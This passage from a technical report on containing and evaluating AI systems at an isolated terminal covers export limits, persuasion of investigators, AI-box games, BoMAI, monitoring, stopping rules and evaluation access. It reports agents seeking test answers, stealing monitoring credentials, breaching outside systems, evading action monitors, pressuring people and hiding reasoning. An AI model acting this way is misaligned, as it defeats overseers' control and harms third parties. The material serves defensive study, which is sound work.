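These risks vary a good deal with the form of the export. The table assumes 200 capped replies a day for the transcripts and 1,000 trials a day for the score.

| Export | Most it can carry | What outsiders can check | What could go wrong in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 400,000 characters, or 2.6 million bits | Everything the system wrote | Someone runs the code, feeds the text to another AI or trains on it |
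| Investigator's summary of 500 words | About 3,000 characters, or 20,000 bits | The investigator's account and any quotations | Readers act on a claim that the system planted |
| Number of trials passed | Less than 10 bits | Only the number | Readers trust a score from a faulty test |

Full transcripts are the best evidence but the hardest to review. Reading one day's worth at an ordinary speed would take more than four hours, and few people read closely for that long. A reviewer who approves hundreds of transcripts at a time probably hasn't read most of them.

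A summary written by the investigator is short enough to review properly, and putting the system's output in the investigator's own words removes most messages hidden in the system's choice of words. It doesn't remove harmful content, because a recipe for a weapon still works when reworded. The investigator also has to write the summary without an AI's help. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summaries written by a model passed on a preference for whales almost completely, but did not pass on a preference for giraffes.

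Scores are the safest to reuse, but they can hide a mistake. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents went looking for the solutions to their own test. A count of passes would be the same whether a model had solved the tasks or found the answers. Someone has to read at least a sample of the transcripts before anyone relies on the score, and they can do that inside the isolated environment.

A sensible default is to export scores, and add a summary with a few short quotations when a score needs explaining. The transcripts stay in the laboratory, where an outside reviewer who doubts the result can read them. If a passage has to leave, it can go on paper to a named person who has agreed not to run it or train on it.

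## The investigator as a route out

A reviewer can check the investigator's notes before they leave the building, but not what the investigator remembers. The investigator also talks to colleagues and has some influence over how the laboratory runs the study. A system with no network connection can therefore still affect the outside world if somebody acts on what it wrote, even when every cable, filter and drive works as designed.

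The system can act through the investigator most directly by asking for an errand. Suppose it reports that a storage fault is spoiling its answers and suggests asking a technician to restart a particular service. The investigator passes this on, and a technician who has never read any of the system's replies changes something on the host. Even if the fault is real, the system has acted on its own equipment through two people.

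An investigator can easily spread the model's claims by repeating them. One who mentions over lunch that the model found a dangerous flaw in a supplier's product may start a rumour that hurts the supplier, whether or not the flaw exists.

The investigator may also ask for a looser restriction. If the gateway keeps cutting off answers mid-sentence, the investigator will want a higher length limit. A system whose answers always ran slightly too long would strengthen the case for raising the limit, even if it never requested the change.

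Messages can reach another session in the same way. For example, an investigator who asks one copy of a model to comment on another's answer carries text across the reset.

### Persuasion, error, attachment and bribery

An investigator might do any of these things for quite different reasons, and the reason affects which precautions work.

| Cause | What the investigator thinks | Would they report it? | What helps most |
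|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Breaking the rule is justified | Perhaps | Giving investigators no control over the boundary |
| Honest error | Nobody is breaking a rule | Yes, if they notice | Clear procedures and a second person |
| Attachment | The system deserves help | Probably not | Changing staff regularly |
| Bribery | The reward is worth the risk | No | Vetting, and splitting duties between people |

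Honest error is the best documented of the four. Wrong task instructions at the AI Security Institute and misconfigured test environments at Irregular contributed to the 2026 incidents, and neither mistake required anyone to want to help the system.

An investigator can become attached to a system without being argued into it. After months of conversation, the investigator may come to feel that resetting the system is cruel, and keep its last message as a memento. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) deals with chatbots that people use for company, and staff who talk to a system for work may well react differently.

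A strong system could bribe the investigator to give it a route out by offering a proof or research idea they would like to publish, which it could deliver during the session. An outside attacker could offer cash for the same help. Personal details about the investigator make either bribe easier. AISI's sandboxed agent worked out its operator's full name, so investigators should use a shared account and keep facts about themselves out of their questions.

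### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence about persuasion at a terminal comes from a game. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI in a private text chat, with another person as its gatekeeper. Each game lasted at least two hours, and he would owe the gatekeeper $10 in the first and $20 in the second if the AI stayed confined. He then wrote down rules for later players:

- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
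- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, has sole power to release the AI and may not consult friends.
- Only a voluntary release counts as a win for the AI.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won both games. He later played three more for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Other people have also had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper released the AI.

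Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. Nobody else can read the conversations, the players chose to take part, and people with a surprising win are more likely to write about it. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later said that they did not care about the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to hold out. A laboratory investigator would have such a reason, but a person playing an AI has only human abilities.

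The game's rules also differ from what a laboratory needs. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape, the AI player still hasn't won, because the gatekeeper didn't mean to release it. A laboratory would count that as a serious failure. The game also gives one person sole control over the boundary, which a laboratory can avoid.

### Experiments on opinions and donations

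There is much better evidence on how well AI systems persuade people in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

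The AI models changed participants' opinions more than any of the human groups did. They led randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and 56 elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight hours preparing. Among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the human groups.

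The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers restricted both its speed and its message length. Unrestricted models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly. Models restricted to 55 words and 92 seconds per message did about as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of these claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. Accuracy mattered less, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

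The gateway's two-minute hold makes it slower than the restricted AI, but its 2,000-character limit allows about 330 words, enough for a typical unrestricted message. Matching the restricted version would require a limit about a sixth as long, and even then the system might argue as well as a champion debater.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

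Those participants had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They had 3,160 people use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

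Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which could easily have been chance, and by about 21 points with the open conversation. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never encountered it. Those who did still moved much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument.

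People also recognised that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, rating it much higher for persuasive intent than a neutral chat, but it still changed their minds. Warning investigators that a system may try to influence them is therefore sensible but not enough.

A terminal session is more like the open conversation than like ordinary chatbot use. The investigator reads every reply closely and may ask about subjects on which the system's influence would be dangerous, such as whether its restrictions are necessary.

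### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

Neither of these studies asked anyone to break a rule. Participants risked nothing by changing an answer about basic income, and the donors gave away pennies they had just received. Trained staff who open a boundary may lose their jobs, and they know beforehand which actions the laboratory forbids. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. A system that convinces an investigator that a rule is pointless may still fail to get them to break it.

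But expertise may not protect staff much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is more relevant to whether staff would relax a rule. Its 53 participants rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. They became stricter or more lenient, depending on which way it pushed, and didn't notice the attempt. The effect was larger two weeks later. The study was small, but it suggests that a waiting period alone may not protect a laboratory from a bad decision to relax a restriction.

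Investigators may also misjudge their own reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people followed a chatbot's moral advice whether or not it gave reasons. It also found evidence that they considered the advice plausible because they had followed it. An investigator could sincerely give a good argument for lifting a restriction even though something else had changed their mind.

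Trained staff sometimes break explicit rules on request. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling, an unknown man phoned hospital nurses, claimed to be a doctor, and asked them to give a patient an overdose of an unapproved (and fictional) drug. Hospital guidelines forbade this, but 21 of the 22 nurses would have done it. The caller relied on a doctor's authority, which an AI system under study doesn't have, though it might gain some of that authority if it had been right about everything for weeks.

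Most of this evidence concerns how people respond to deliberate attempts to influence them, and a system at a terminal may never make one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies with 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people change afterwards. A laboratory studying a new system usually knows neither figure. At least one agent has tried social pressure without being told to. During the AI Security Institute's tests, it invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer.

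A laboratory should therefore assume that a capable system could change an investigator's opinion of a restriction within one session. Nobody knows how often this would lead the investigator to break a rule. Even if it happened in only one session in a thousand, a laboratory that ran 250 sessions a year would have about a 22% chance of at least one violation each year.

### Locking the operator in with the system

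Another approach is to remove the system's reason to use the person. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical system called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which learns to maximise a reward. It works in episodes:

1. An operator starts an episode in a sealed room, and the door locks.
2. BoMAI shows text on a screen. The operator types a response and gives a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this up to a fixed number of times.
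3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining exchange. Only then does the door open.
4. The operator leaves, and nothing more happens until an operator starts the next episode.

BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's total reward. In an episode of 100 exchanges, persuading the operator to leave after 60 could lose it up to 40 points, and anything the operator did outside would come too late to change the total. If BoMAI understood this, it would have no reason to send the operator on an errand, even one it knew would give it power.

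But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could wrongly conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, not the number the operator typed. Both theories fit all the evidence BoMAI has as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory. If it settled on the wrong one, it could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number.

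Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, ten extra units reduce the weight to about a thousandth. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events, so it should need more memory than a theory that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

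The safety theorem is about "benign" theories, in which the rewards don't depend on outside events that BoMAI caused during the same episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that:

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign theory) = 1

This probability approaches 1 as the memory penalty gets harsher. The proof assumes that the true theory of the world is among those BoMAI considers, and that every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the closed room lets no information out.

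The assumption about memory is plausible but has little evidence. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simple control tasks and found that successful programs used more memory on larger tasks. They offer this only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption. The assumption about the true account makes BoMAI impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The theorem also doesn't specify which episode "from some episode onwards" refers to. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards before it knows enough to make elaborate plans, but they have only an informal argument for this.

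The room would also be hard to build. The design puts the operator in a glass box surrounded by near-vacuum and concrete. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and explosives go off if the pressure changes. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps the same basic arrangement.

Unlike BoMAI, today's language models normally receive no rewards during a terminal session. They start with tendencies from earlier training, which may have included long tasks with effects beyond one conversation, and locking the door doesn't change those tendencies.

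Even with BoMAI, the operator would eventually leave and remember what the system wrote. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may be wrong, and a wrong answer can cause outside harm that the system didn't intend. Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause outside damage unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that it could cause such damage only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. An investigator can't easily do nothing, because their job is to report what they learned. They also can't refuse to help the system if they don't know they are helping it.

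An ordinary laboratory can still adopt the rule that opening the door ends the session. The gateway closes the conversation and the host resets before anyone leaves, so an investigator can't step out to check something and bring the result back to the same conversation. The system then gets no feedback on whether an errand worked, which it could use to adjust its next request, unless someone mentions the result in a later session.

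### Rules for investigators

Above all, investigators should have no control over the boundary. They hold no administrator passwords or keys to the machine room, and they can't change the gateway's limits. If they want a change, they write down their reasons after the session, and somebody who has never talked to the system decides. An investigator whom the system has persuaded must then convince another person without its help. None of the persuasion experiments tested this rule, but people can't give away access they don't have. Banks divide duties between employees for the same reason. The laboratory must also lock away the cable and sockets, because anyone at the terminal could otherwise reach them.

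Two people should attend each session. One asks the questions. The other checks each question against the plan and can end the session, but never types. This rule is borrowed from fields such as the handling of nuclear weapons and bank vaults. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game with a committee of gatekeepers but left it for others to try. A second person helps most against error and bribery. The system's replies could persuade both people if both read them, so it is better for the second person to see only the questions.

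Velez and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support for planning the questions in advance. The covert chatbot had little effect partly because its subject rarely came up, and a plan can keep risky subjects from coming up at all. But the users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the rest, even though they encountered more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings. The plan should allow follow-up questions on its listed subjects and leave new subjects for another session. Researchers often register their plans before an experiment, as both persuasion teams did, which makes it harder to change them unnoticed.

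The evidence for short sessions is weaker than it might seem. Many people changed their minds within fourteen minutes, so any session long enough to be useful also leaves time for persuasion. At one reply every two minutes, half an hour allows 15 replies, or about 5,000 words. That is nearly three times what an unrestricted AI wrote in a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The evidence supports a limit on total words better than a limit on time, because people's opinions changed more when the persuader made more claims. Short sessions are still a sensible precaution against tiredness and mistakes.

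Changing investigators every few weeks is an easy precaution against attachment, but little evidence supports it. Velez and colleagues found that average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. Covert persuasion seemed to work better on people who trusted the chatbot, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The experiments support fairly well the rule that someone who has not spoken with the system must approve every export, because they suggest that people often fail to notice false claims or recognise what influenced them. The reviewer may be just as bad at spotting a false claim by reading it, so any important claim needs an independent check before it leaves as a finding. Reviewers cannot approve what investigators say in casual conversation, so the laboratory has to rely on investigators to treat whatever the system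 told them as unconfirmed and not repeat it until somebody has checked it.

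## Checking the isolation, watching sessions and shutting down

The precautions for cables, files and staff depend on the laboratory having set everything up as planned. A mistake can easily go unnoticed, as Irregular's accidental internet connection did. Staff therefore have to test the isolation and decide beforehand what would make them stop a session.

### Before a session

The first step is an inventory. AISI sorts sandbox controls by whether they restrict the tools a model can use, its access to the host machine, or its contact with other systems over a network. An isolated terminal needs a list for each. The network list should contain only the terminal's cable and the link to the recorder. To check this, one person follows every cable from the host to its far end, while another works from purchase records and the building's wiring plan. Anything that appears on only one of their lists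 needs an explanation. They should also ask who has visited since the last session, because tracing cables won't reveal a laptop that a contractor connected and then removed.

Staff then try to break the isolation themselves. Before loading the model weights, they run a small test program on the host, in the sandbox and on the terminal. The program tries to reach an outside machine as ordinary software would, with web requests, name lookups and time requests, among others. Every attempt should fail, but a reported failure doesn't prove the isolation works. The program may be broken, so staff should first check that it succeeds on a networked machine. A request can also get out while a firewall blocks the reply, and the program would still report a failure, so someone has to watch the outside machine for anything that arrives. If the host has no outside cable, a technician can plug a recording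 device into each unused socket to see whether the host sends anything.

Someone could still plug in a cable between sessions, so a shorter automatic check should run at the start of each one, and the gateway should not open the conversation unless the check passes. The check confirms that every unused network socket is dead, that the host's software has the same hash as the master copy, and that nobody has changed the gateway's limits. It must finish before the model starts, since a system that can run code might alter the results.

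The recorder is hard to check because it cannot send confirmation back over its one-way link. The gateway can instead send it a random six-digit code. A staff member reads the code from the recorder's own screen and types it into the gateway, which then opens the session. This shows that the log is working and that a person has looked at it.

After its incident in July 2026, AISI added checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route. Investigators at a terminal can do something similar by working through their questions with only the material that the system will have. A person can then notice a missing file before the system goes looking for it.

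### During a session

The recorder already keeps the questions and replies, but it should also log what the host does, such as which programs start, which files change and whether anything tries to open a connection. The host can send these records through the gateway. Because they originate on the host, the system might falsify or stop them. A partial remedy is a "heartbeat", a short message that the host sends every ten seconds, with an alarm that goes off if the messages stop.

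Staff can also make later tampering easy to spot by chaining the log entries together. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* is a cryptographic hash function, the recorder computes:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Each hash depends on all the entries before it, so changing entry 40 changes every hash from there on. At the end of the session, two people write the last hash on paper and sign it. If anyone edits the log afterwards, its last hash will no longer match the signed one. The hashes can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

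The recorder and the alarms should not share any passwords with the host. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. One lesson OpenAI drew was that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

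An isolated host has no reason to contact anything outside, so a single attempt is enough to justify an alarm. This is much simpler than monitoring a networked cluster, where software has to pick out a few suspicious connections from an enormous number of ordinary ones. Before turning on the alarm, staff have to switch off automatic update checks and similar background processes, which would otherwise trigger it repeatedly.

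Staff also have to test the alarms by planting events that should set them off. If the monitors catch 20 planted events out of 20, staff can be 95% confident only that the true detection rate is above about 86%. To be equally confident that it is above 95%, they would need 59 catches in a row, because monitors with a 95% detection rate would catch 59 in a row less than one time in twenty. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of event that staff planted.

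Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their tests because of the volume of data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A terminal capped at 200 replies a day doesn't have this problem, since the investigator reads every reply. An AI monitor could still help with the host's much longer records, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

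Alerts should also come fast enough to act on during the session. The AI Security Institute's general security monitoring detected its agents' activity only after the fact, so the institute promised monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test, and had it in place by 1 October. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). A half-hour session would be over by then, so a terminal's alarm should sound in the room and make the gateway withhold the next reply.

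### The alert on 27 June

An alarm is of little use if the staff who receive it let the work continue. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its network. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Less than two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face.

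An earlier sign had come about a month before, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this evaluation also continued. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

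Detection and investigation both worked on 27 June. Whoever was on call then had to judge whether to interrupt the test. People in that position have to weigh the certain loss from interrupting an expensive test against a danger that may never materialise, and understandably they sometimes choose to continue.

AISI's staff responded very differently to their own alert a month later, on the morning of 28 July, when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had submitted a malicious code change to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. But the agents' activity had begun on 25 July,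 and AISI had missed it for about three days.

Stopping on 27 June might not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI took the package store offline in early July, but the repair soon failed. A stop gives the laboratory time to find and close the route, but only if it doesn't restart too soon.

### The US and Australian guidance

Governments published advice on these problems in the autumn. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. NIST took part through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November.

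Much of the advice in these two documents applies to air-gapped terminals, though neither is specifically about them. The US agencies had in mind agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, whereas an investigator at a terminal supervises every exchange. The Australian guidance covers tests of hacking ability, especially those in which a model can run code, use a network, or work with some of its safeguards switched off. The Australian column below draws on the publication's summary and its four key actions.

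| Subject | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give agents only the access that their task needs | Limit permissions; use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly |
| Allowlists | Use a strict one where possible, and send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway | Work out how agents could misuse network access; no allowlist among the key actions |
| Single-use infrastructure | Use it where possible | Not among the key actions |
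| Shutdown tests | Build ways to stop agents quickly; test controls before relying on them; hold drills | Test emergency shutdown; make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test |
| Human oversight | Involve executives in decisions to pause or restart | Plan for human oversight; senior leaders authorise tests and manage the risks |

The allowlist for an isolated host is easy to write because it has no outside entries. Single-use infrastructure is harder to provide, since a laboratory can't throw away a cluster after every session. A full reset between sessions comes close, because the software is single-use even though the hardware is reused.

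The Australian advice on shutdown is more useful because it includes a test of the emergency procedure itself. Staff should cut the power while the host is under heavy load and time how long the host takes to stop. They may find that a backup battery keeps it running.

The US agencies also define an incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise a policy, control or security measure, whether or not they affect anyone outside. A near-miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable risk of it. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's team saw in May seems to meet the definition of an incident. An NSA press release (2026) describes incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts". A laboratory using that wording could have decided that the same access was not an incident.

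### A stopping rule for a terminal session

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios and a way to enforce it automatically. They also call for severity scores but leave a common scale to future work. A terminal can do without a scale if every item on a short list has the same result. For example, staff could agree to stop the session at once if:

- the host, sandbox or terminal tries to contact anything outside the inventory, even if the attempt fails;
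- anyone finds a cable, wireless signal or device that isn't on the inventory;
- the log has a gap, or the heartbeat is missing for 30 seconds;
- the system changes or tries to change a test, a log, a monitor or one of its own restrictions;
- the system uses something from an earlier session that the reset should have removed;
- a reply asks someone to alter the boundary, contact a third party or carry something out of the room;
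- an alarm sounds and nobody can explain it within two minutes;
- anyone present asks to stop, for any reason.

The gateway closes the conversation automatically when it detects an attempted connection or a gap in the log. If the session has to stop for any other reason, the second person in the room ends it with a switch, without needing the investigator's agreement. If staff find a live outside connection, they unplug it before doing anything else. They then freeze the host, which halts its programs but keeps the contents of its memory. If freezing fails, they cut the power, even though this erases its memory.

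Under this rule, the session ends unless the sign has an ordinary explanation, so nobody in the room has to decide whether the sign is serious enough. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The unauthorised internet access in May would have triggered the rule a month before that alert.

The rule also applies whatever the cause of the system's behaviour. The US definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, for instance through instructions hidden in a file. That distinction is useful in an investigation, but nobody can make it reliably during a session.

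Such a strict rule would be expensive for a test that keeps thousands of machines busy for days, but it wastes little time at a terminal. If a laboratory ran 250 half-hour sessions a year and one in ten ended in a false alarm, it would lose at most twelve and a half hours. The bigger problem is that people stop taking frequent alarms seriously, so staff should fix the cause of each false alarm before the next session, without changing the threshold. Some studies will need an exception, which should be in the plan before the session starts. For example, an investigator who wants to know whether a system asks for more access can't end the session every time it does.

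### After a stop

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), a summary of US practices, puts evidence collection before shutdown. At a terminal, freezing the host stops the system and preserves the evidence. Staff can then copy the host's memory and disks, save the gateway's settings, and photograph the cables before anyone moves them. Everyone present writes down what they remember before discussing it. The copies may contain the model weights or programs the system wrote, so they stay inside the boundary, and investigators examine them on another isolated machine. Good practice for this is still developing, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work.

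Whatever set off the alarm may have happened before without anyone noticing. A laboratory with a complete log can search its past sessions for it. AISI's staff reviewed every run of the evaluation, using automated searches and expert reading, and began auditing earlier evaluations.

The host then needs a full rebuild from the master copy, because an agent may leave behind something that another can use. It also needs new passwords and keys, since a later agent could still use the old ones after a rebuild. On 19 July, a model in a separate OpenAI test found signing keys left over from earlier agents' activity and used them to create a new administrator credential. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed the instructions.

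Before restarting, staff should find out what caused the alarm, close the route, and pass all the pre-session tests again. Johnson reports that the US agencies want executives to be personally involved in such decisions after hearing the risks. In a laboratory, the person involved should be someone senior who hasn't talked to the system. AISI committed to making specific changes before resuming its riskiest tests, and the first phase of that work took about two months.

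When staff can't find the cause of an alarm, they could move the study to different hardware, or repeat the session with a less capable model to see whether the alarm sounds again. If they restart the same equipment because nothing else has gone wrong, they are taking the same risk as the staff on call on 27 June.

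## What can be measured through an isolated terminal

Test scores can be wrong even when the isolation passes every check. The model may have held back an answer it knew, failed a task because the sandbox lacked a tool, or behaved well because it guessed that it was being tested. An investigator's chance of noticing these errors depends a good deal on how much of the system they can see.

### What each level of access allows

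*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that developers give outside evaluators into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only question the model and read what it writes. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal activity. White-box access gives them full access, including the ability to train the model further. The reasoning that many models write before they answer counts as black-box, because it is also text from the model. At a terminal it makes sense to treat this reasoning separately, since it can be many times longer than the answer.

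| What the investigator can see | What it allows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Tests of knowledge; attempts to get past the model's safeguards | A model that refuses or holds back looks like one that can't answer |
| Visible reasoning as well | Telling a refusal from a lack of ability; spotting a plan to cheat | The model may leave things out or work without writing |
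| Weights and internal activity | Exact probabilities; searches for hidden triggers; further training | A pattern inside the model may not mean what it seems to |

Questions and answers are enough to show that a model can do something. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a demonstration a lower bound on the model's capabilities. A failure is harder to interpret. Even if the developer supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the model could still be deliberately underperforming. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

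Visible reasoning helps with this problem. If a model writes out a correct method and then declines to give the answer, lack of knowledge isn't the reason. But written working is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers, according to AISI tests described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

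A log of actions can miss even more. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all Mythos 5.2 runs. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

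Long reasoning is hard to display on a terminal. At 2,000 characters per reply, 20,000 words of reasoning would fill about 60 replies. The laboratory can send the reasoning to the recorder and show the investigator only the answer. Someone else then reads the reasoning inside the boundary, which also reduces the investigator's exposure to persuasive text.

### Inspecting a model on its own host

Some measurements are very slow when an investigator can only read the model's replies. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer once in 1,000 tries. The investigator needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 15 days at 200 replies a day. A program with access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can calculate the chance of that answer from a single run. But the calculation covers only the exact wording someone thought to check, so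 the investigator still has to read ordinary replies to find answers nobody anticipated.

Tlaie and Farrell describe several methods that require deeper access to the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time, to make it easier to interpret. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the internal activity to see how behaviour changes. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, can help find a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model behave differently. Researchers can also train the model further and compare its safety before and after. On an isolated host, they should train a copy and erase it afterwards.

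An isolated host makes this work easier partly because the work involves so much data. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), then at two bytes per number it generates 2 MB per token, or about 1 GB for a 500-token reply whose text takes up only 2 kB. Over a remote connection, the developer must either send those numbers out or let the evaluator run programs beside the model. Both are risky. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may be able to work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities alone, and Tlaie and Farrell warn that the model itself could be stolen.

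If the tools run inside the boundary, the gigabytes of data can stay there too. The laboratory might export only a sentence, such as "the search found no backdoor in 400 tests". This lets the evaluator examine much more of the model while taking out less data.

This conflicts with the rule that investigators shouldn't control the host. The laboratory can resolve the conflict by giving the inspection to a colleague who never talks to the system and who uses tools that staff checked and installed beforehand. The tools' reports need the same care as any other export, because the system's activity partly determines their contents. Inspection also isn't sufficient on its own yet. AISI concluded in December 2026 that other methods can't fully replace visible reasoning.

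### What the model knows

An isolated terminal is well suited to testing whether a model knows how to make a certain toxin, because the model can't look anything up and has to answer from its weights. A networked test can't guarantee this. When OpenAI's agents were given a networked test, they went looking for the solutions.

Isolation doesn't help if the model saw the questions during training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models that other researchers examined, and other work showing that such leaks inflate scores. An investigator therefore needs new questions, and a terminal is a good place to use them because they needn't pass through anyone else's server. Similarly, volunteers submit models to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which tests the models on unseen data in a sequestered environment.

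Chance also affects the score. If a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on its 60% is about seven percentage points either way. That margin covers only questions of the same kind, so a model that scores 60% on textbook chemistry may do much better or worse at practical chemistry. The score also understates what the model could find out with a search engine. If the laboratory wants to know how much a finished product would help a criminal, it has to add a search tool or state that it tested the model without one.

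### Long tasks and offline substitutes

Testing whether a model can finish a job that takes hours and needs tools requires more than conversation. The laboratory has to let the model run programs in a sandbox on the host and provide local substitutes for whatever it would normally get from the internet.

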